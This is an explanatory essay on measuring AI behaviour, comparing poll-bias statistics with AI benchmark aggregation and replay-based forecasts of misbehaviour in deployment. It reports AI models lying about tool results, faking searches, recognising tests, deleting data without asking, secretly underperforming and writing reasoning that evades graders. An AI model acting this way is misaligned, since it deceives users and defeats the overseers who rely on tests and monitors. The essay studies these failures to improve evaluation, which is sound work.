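Part of an early poll's apparent error may be a real change in opinion. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, separate the two by treating the election result as a single look at voters' true preferences, which otherwise stay hidden. From that known point, their model lets preferences wander backwards in time by a small random amount each day. What the wandering can't explain is polling error. Taken singly, a poll then counts towards the estimate of shared bias in proportion to:

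1 / (τ² + days before the election × γ²)

where γ is the typical daily change in preferences. With τ at 2 points and γ at 0.3, a poll taken three weeks before the election has 68% of the weight of one taken on the day, and a poll taken 100 days before has 31%. If preferences barely move, early polls keep nearly all their weight. An AI aggregator might discount tests of older versions of a model in the same way, though this is only an analogy.

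The earlier model allowed only a straight-line change in bias over time, so its estimates could count a late swing as polling error. In Pennsylvania in 2008, adding early polls favorable to the Republican shifted its estimate to show that polls had overstated support for the Democrat. Across presidential contests, in 30% of cases the direction of its estimated bias depended on how many days of polling it included, compared with 17% for the new model. Tierney and Volfovsky conclude that earlier estimates of bias were about 10% too extreme for presidential elections and 25% too extreme for Senate elections. Some shared error remained, with polls overstating support for the Democratic presidential candidate by about 2 points in 2016 and 2020.

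### Why adding evaluators stops helping

If k evaluators each have an independent error and all have a shared one, the typical error of their average is:

error = √(shared error² + independent error²/k)

If five evaluators each have an independent error of 3 points and share an error of 2, their average has an error of √(4 + 9/5), or 2.4 points. An analyst who assumed all the errors were independent would calculate 1.3 from the spread of their scores and report a 95% margin of 2.6 points instead of 4.7. Twenty evaluators would reduce the error to 2.1, but adding more could not reduce it below 2.

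Reducing the error that evaluators share is more effective than adding evaluators. Doubling the number of evaluators from five to ten lowers the total error from 2.4 to 2.2, while keeping five and halving their shared error lowers it to 1.7. Evaluators could reduce the shared error by checking a grader they all use against human labels, or by replacing scenarios that every model recognises as tests.

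Adding a sixth evaluator with a different method can also help. Suppose its total error is 3.6 points, the same as each of the others', but unrelated to theirs. The best weights would then be 31% for the sixth evaluator and about 14% for each of the others, and the combined error would fall to 2.0 points. If the sixth evaluator shared the 2-point error, the combined error would fall only to 2.3. An unusual evaluator can therefore deserve extra weight, but weighting by agreement would tend to give it less.

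Polling analysts know the average size of the shared error from hundreds of past elections. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend adding this average to stated margins of error, but AI evaluators have no comparable record.

### How AI indexes set their weights

Most AI aggregators combine different tests rather than repeated measurements of one rate. Their weights therefore partly reflect a judgment about how much each ability or risk matters, which can't be derived from a statistical rule.

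Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index both measure capability, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the latter. AILuminate measures how models respond to hazardous requests, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains its grades. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices.

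| Index | Measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | Capability | 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. Of the nine tests, four count 15%, three 10% and two 5% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Capability | No fixed weights; a statistical fit determines each benchmark's influence |
| AILuminate v1.0 | Safety of model responses | Every response counts equally, and each of 12 hazards has the same number of prompts |
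| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Companies' safety practices | One-sixth for each of six domains; reviewers choose the weights within a domain |

Artificial Analysis doesn't weight by sample size. AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, and AA-Briefcase, with 91 long office tasks, each count for 15%. Weighting by sample size would give them 58% and 2%.

The Epoch index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It fits a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark:

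expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. When a model's capability is close to a benchmark's difficulty, the benchmark's influence on the model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to its squared slope divided by its squared noise. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. If they were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would have about seven times the influence.

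Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The statistical model treats the noise in different benchmarks as independent. If a developer trained on material resembling many of the benchmarks, its models' scores would rise together and the index would count the rise as a gain in capability.

AILuminate compares a system's rate of violating responses with that of a reference built from the two best small open models. A system earns "Very Good" if its rate is below half the reference rate, and "Good" if its rate is 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate. "Excellent" requires a rate under 0.1%. Suppose a system gives violating answers to 12% of prompts about weapons of mass destruction and to none of the others. Its overall rate is 1%, so if the reference rate were 3%, it would earn "Very Good". AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, so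 readers who check those grades would see the problem.

Seven experts grade nine companies for the AI Safety Index, though not every expert grades every domain. The institute averages their grades within each of the six domains, then averages the results. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall. It received a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, and would still have had a C+ overall with an F in that domain.

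All the reviewers work from the same evidence sheets, which rely mainly on public information. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A false claim could therefore mislead all seven reviewers. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

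Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index, which measures how safely models behave, on December 1. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. Models score higher both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

### Two safety rankings that nearly match

Close agreement between two very different tests looks like strong evidence that both are right. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found such a case at OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each response contained any misaligned behaviour.

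They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates multi-turn scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining oversight. Across the eleven models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This was surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

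Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is correct. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as hallucination or giving in to users too readily, and only slightly on the rare failures Petri was built to find. They call the second explanation the more cautious one.

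If the first explanation is right, cheap tests on ordinary chats deserve some weight in judging serious risks. If the second is right, averaging the two scores would count the same everyday failures twice and leave the serious ones almost unmeasured. Comparing the WildChat ranking with only Petri's scores for deception or undermining oversight would help show which explanation is right.

Other factors could have raised the correlation. Both methods showed similar trends over time, so some of the agreement may only reflect the models' release dates. The judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The researchers also had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from release dates. Even a high rank correlation would not show that either method's rates are accurate.

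### The case against one combined number

A single score is convenient for a buyer choosing between models, and it can reduce noise when several evaluators measure the same quantity. But when they measure different risks, a single score can hide a bad result on one risk behind a good result on another.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models with the same family of methods that Epoch AI uses to measure capability. It found that the benchmarks duplicate one another and that three separate factors explain most of the differences between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. In an average score, a model could therefore offset frequent falsehoods by refusing almost everything. Duplication can also give one factor more weight than intended. If five of the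 eight benchmarks mainly measured strictness, those five would make up 62.5% of an equally weighted score.

Jailbreak tests measure another risk. MLCommons graded 39 systems on ordinary hazardous prompts and again under jailbreak attacks. None did better under attack. Three earned "Very Good" on the ordinary prompts, but none got above "Good" under attack. A company whose product is open to the public needs the jailbreak grade more than an average of the two.

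Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, lists the results for each benchmark separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a single attack attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards against chemical misuse and a 6.2% chance for biological misuse. As an agent, the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Averaging the three figures would give 6.6%, which is not a meaningful rate because the first two measure successful attacks and the third measures cheating.

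Averaging is most dangerous when one evaluator finds something serious. Suppose four evaluators each run 1,000 short tasks and never see a model try to disable its monitoring. A fifth runs 1,000 longer tasks and sees this in 10 of them. The average is 0.2%, but if only long tasks give the model an opportunity, the four zeros are not evidence about long tasks, where the best estimate is 1%. MLCommons similarly warns that a good result on its own benchmark shows only that the tests found no critical weakness.

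Some capability tests already let a serious failure override a model's successes. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, a model that breaks a guardrail scores zero on the task, however many objectives it completed. A safety index could similarly cap a model's overall grade until its developer fixes a confirmed serious problem.

Acting on every alarming result would be a mistake, though. If 20 independent evaluators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Before a finding overrides the average, someone should read the transcripts, rule out faults in the grader and software, and have another evaluator rerun the same scenarios. The rerun also has to be large enough to count as evidence. By the rule of three, a true rate of 1% becomes implausible only after about 300 runs in which the behavior never appears.

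## Checking corrected estimates against behaviour in deployment

An evaluator can correct for grader mistakes, reweight the prompts, adjust for the model recognising that it is being tested and average several results, and still publish a precise estimate that is wrong. Each correction depends on an assumption that the test results can't confirm. In the earlier example, the raw misbehaviour rate was 2.8% and the adjusted rate was 5.8%, and more runs of the same tests couldn't show which was right. Just as an election settles a disagreement between pollsters, measuring how often the model misbehaves after release could settle this one.

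### Freezing the forecast and the grader

Before release, the evaluator writes down a forecast for each behaviour and commits to a grader, its instructions, a measurement period and a scoring rule. After release, the same grader labels a random sample of live responses. The evaluator then compares the forecast with the live rate and with the prediction of a simpler method. If the evaluator could adjust the grader after seeing the live rate, they could bring that rate closer to the forecast.

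The live rate has sampling error too. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses will appear about 70 times in a sample of 700,000, so the margin of error is about 23% of the rate. With 200,000 responses, the margin is about 44%.

The forecast and the live rate also have to describe the same system. OpenAI estimated in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that about 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The estimate covered the model without the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower. Comparing 0.056% with the rate users experienced would make an accurate forecast look too high.

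### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The most detailed published check of this kind is OpenAI's deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues took random conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. The share of these responses that contain misbehaviour is the forecast of the rate in deployment. Because the conversations are a random sample of past use, the forecast needs no reweighting as long as people use the new model as they used the existing one.

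The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 graded only the final response in each conversation, using the same instructions for replayed and live traffic.

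The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the real test, because the team registered them publicly and fixed them before looking at the live results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The live sample for GPT-5.4 ran from 7 to 21 days after release. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for five of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
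|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but its rate more than tripled. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

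### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They first checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among the disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

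The gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where the test had found no failures in any model. Without the extremism cases, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, it is 20 against 16. Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, so most of the comparison is retrospective.

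Predicting the actual rate is harder, especially from challenging prompts, whose failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use. To convert one into the other, the team fitted a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models:

log(live rate) = α × log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β

Such a line is fragile because it estimates two unknowns from only three points. For non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 in deployment. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation's forecast was closer than the line's in 6 of 9 categories.

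The strength of this result depends on which forecasts one counts. Those registered on March 6, before release, did not clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13, where p is the chance of a lead at least this large if neither method were better). Williams and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after release but before anyone had looked at the live results. These beat the challenging prompts more clearly (p = 0.006). They later found an error that had weakened the challenging-prompt estimates, and correcting it raised p to 0.047. They don't treat this figure as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

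The simulation scored slightly worse on average than the simplest forecast, which is that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model, although it was closer in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison is biased towards the simulation, though, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the categories that changed most, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be.

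Other summary figures look less impressive beside the same baseline. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of this reflects that some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across models. Repeating GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 gives about the same median error, and the largest error is about fivefold.

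### The scoring rule decides which misses count

The average score in these comparisons comes from the binomial log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is p and the grader finds K cases in N live responses, then:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average, but common behaviours dominate the total. The simulation's forecast for extremism was 3.5 times too low, yet this raised its score only about one-fortieth as much as its 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts. The simulation would have scored better overall than the no-change forecast if the fabricated-facts category had been left out. Leaving out lying about tools, where it did very well, would have made its deficit two and a half times as large.

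A developer more worried about extremism than about invented facts should therefore choose weights that reflect this before seeing the outcomes. The alternative is the multiplicative error, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller, which Williams and colleagues use for most of their descriptive results. This error is the same for rates of 1 and 2 per 100,000 as for rates of 100 and 200 per 100,000, but at the lower rates much of the apparent error can be chance.

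### An error budget for the forecast

A forecast can miss because the replay differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken. Once the new model is in use, the developer can separate the two by replaying its own conversations with the same model:

forecast / live rate = (replay of new conversations / live rate) × (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations)

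The first ratio measures the error from the environment, such as a search tool that behaves differently in the replay. This error is like the effect of moving a survey from the telephone to the web. The second ratio measures the error from the prompt population, which is like the error from polling with an out-of-date list of voters. Like other survey errors, the two can cancel, so improving only the environment could make a forecast worse.

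For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

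A developer can check the replay environment before releasing a new model by running the old model on its own past conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5's forecasts and found "sometimes significant biases". If the replay produces 8 cases per 100,000 and the live rate was 16, an evaluator might double the new model's forecast. This correction would work only if the environment affects both models equally, which is doubtful for behaviour that depends on how a particular model uses a tool.

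The prompt population also changes while a model is in use. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. Because of this variation, the live rate is a reference point only for the weeks in which it was measured.

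### How often models recognise live traffic as a test

Replay also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write responses in traditional tests, replayed conversations and live traffic. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test, and other graders searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested or oversight.

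| Measure | Traditional tests | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of live traffic on all three measures. OpenAI reports that the model classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests. The live conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In the traditional tests, the model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

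Replaying real conversations is therefore more promising than reweighting the results of tests that the model nearly always recognises. It also helps detect misbehaviour triggered by situations that tests rarely include. A situation that arises in 10% of past conversations will arise in about 10% of the replays, so the replays would probably expose a model that misbehaves only in that situation.

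As in EvalDetectBench, the classification rates measure what a model can infer from a finished transcript, not what it infers while working. The same model also wrote the replayed and live responses, whereas a new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect the change in style.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent's next step depends on files, web services and other things outside the conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then gave a GPT-5.4 judge a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation,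 a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services. The team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so a different judge might still detect the difference.

Replays of GPT-5.4's coding work produced misbehaviour rates similar to those in the original traffic from OpenAI's staff. This is evidence that the environment is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

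OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A grader flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 replays by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out, but the comparison doesn't establish how often either model misbehaves in live use.

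Test recognition was a bigger problem here than in the chat replays. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so some of the gap may come from differences between models. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is mildly reassuring, but Astra may have recognised some tests without mentioning it, which could have affected its behaviour.

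### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's researchers replayed about 100,000 of these with recent models and compared the results with live rates. The findings appear in a paper and in a blog post by Sheahan and Carroll, who explain that some figures differ because they included more models.

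| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Overall accuracy | Average error of 2.44×, against 1.75× with OpenAI's own traffic | 95% of estimates within about 11× |
| Average error on misalignment, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Average error on misalignment, grader doesn't see it | 3.1× | 4.0× |

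WildChat estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but they are usually too imprecise to show whether a model meets a safety limit. If the estimate is 20 per 100,000, an error of up to 11-fold in either direction means the rate in deployment could be anywhere from about 2 to 220 per 100,000. The estimates are also unreliable for deciding which of two models is better. Williams and colleagues found that they ranked pairs of OpenAI models correctly 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

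Grading without the model's reasoning, as most outside evaluators would have to, increased the average error only a little. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain, presumably because the doubt appears only in the reasoning.

Tests using WildChat found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one, even though the conversations came from models that predated the behaviour. The estimates were otherwise poor for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories they considered most relevant to agents. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6× for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. The two figures must use different kinds of average, so the 37 is better read as a warning than as a typical error.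 The live rates also came from ChatGPT, where agents are less common than in coding products, so they provide little evidence about how well WildChat would substitute for agents' traffic.

WildChat contains only conversations with OpenAI models, so it is unclear whether it predicts the behaviour of other companies' models as well as it does OpenAI's. Other developers could check by comparing WildChat results with results from their own traffic, and they could publish the errors without releasing any conversations.

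### Checks by other developers

Published checks by other developers seem to be rarer and more limited. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI checked its Beam model's responses for remarks about being tested, comparing safety evaluations with WildChat prompts, which it used instead of live traffic to represent deployment.

Reflection AI is also running a live trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models act on their own. Beam manages a vending business in Reflection AI's New York office, where it sets prices, orders stock and deals with customers. Andon Labs limits its spending and requires human approval for bank transfers, so the researchers record what Beam attempts as well as what it achieves. They plan to turn selected moments into scenarios they can replay many times with Beam and other models. One small business is too narrow a setting to estimate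 how often models misbehave in general use, but the trial could show whether they act differently in a replay of a real situation.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents. Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes to catch faults before customers encounter them, then bases release decisions on live outcomes. The simulations revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank doesn't expect them to reproduce live behaviour exactly. It uses them to screen out bad versions, which requires less accuracy than forecasting a rate.

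### What a match with live traffic leaves out

A forecast can match the live rate when both are wrong, because the same grader measures both. The forecast and the live rate for help with violent wrongdoing were each 15.9 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 of every 100,000 acceptable responses and missed nothing, both figures should be about 6 per 100,000, but they would still match. People would have to label a sample of the live responses, both flagged and unflagged, to find such an error.

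The live sample also leaves out many conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files. If the excluded conversations made up 40% of all use and had three times the misbehaviour rate of the rest, a measured rate of 20 per 100,000 would mean an overall rate of 36. Comparing the forecast with the live rate can't reveal this difference, because both leave out the same kinds of conversations.

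Very rare behaviour may not appear in the replayed conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, but this helps only if the old conversations contain situations that could trigger the failure.

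The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The team assumed that its automated audit would catch any misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 live responses. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. The main evidence that it works is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the team already knew about that behaviour, which was fairly common.

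A model that hides its misbehaviour would have low measured rates in both the replay and live use. The graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect many kinds of deception, and OpenAI found this reasoning less informative in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, researchers told the models to follow rules when writing their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When told to underperform secretly, Astra could do so without being caught by graders designed to look for it. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it hides misbehaviour in ordinary use. But a close match between forecast and live rates can't rule out that it does.

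A forecast may also fail because the developer acted on it. If a developer sees a high predicted rate and fixes the problem before release, the live rate will be lower than the forecast. If the developer cancels the release, there is no live rate to compare it with. To keep the comparison fair, the developer should make a new forecast for the version it releases and publish the earlier one alongside it.

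Past conversations can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. If a new model can work alone for a week, its users will give it tasks that nobody gave the old one. Replaying a single response also misses the user's reaction and what the model does next, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5 models that were successive versions of one product, and warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.
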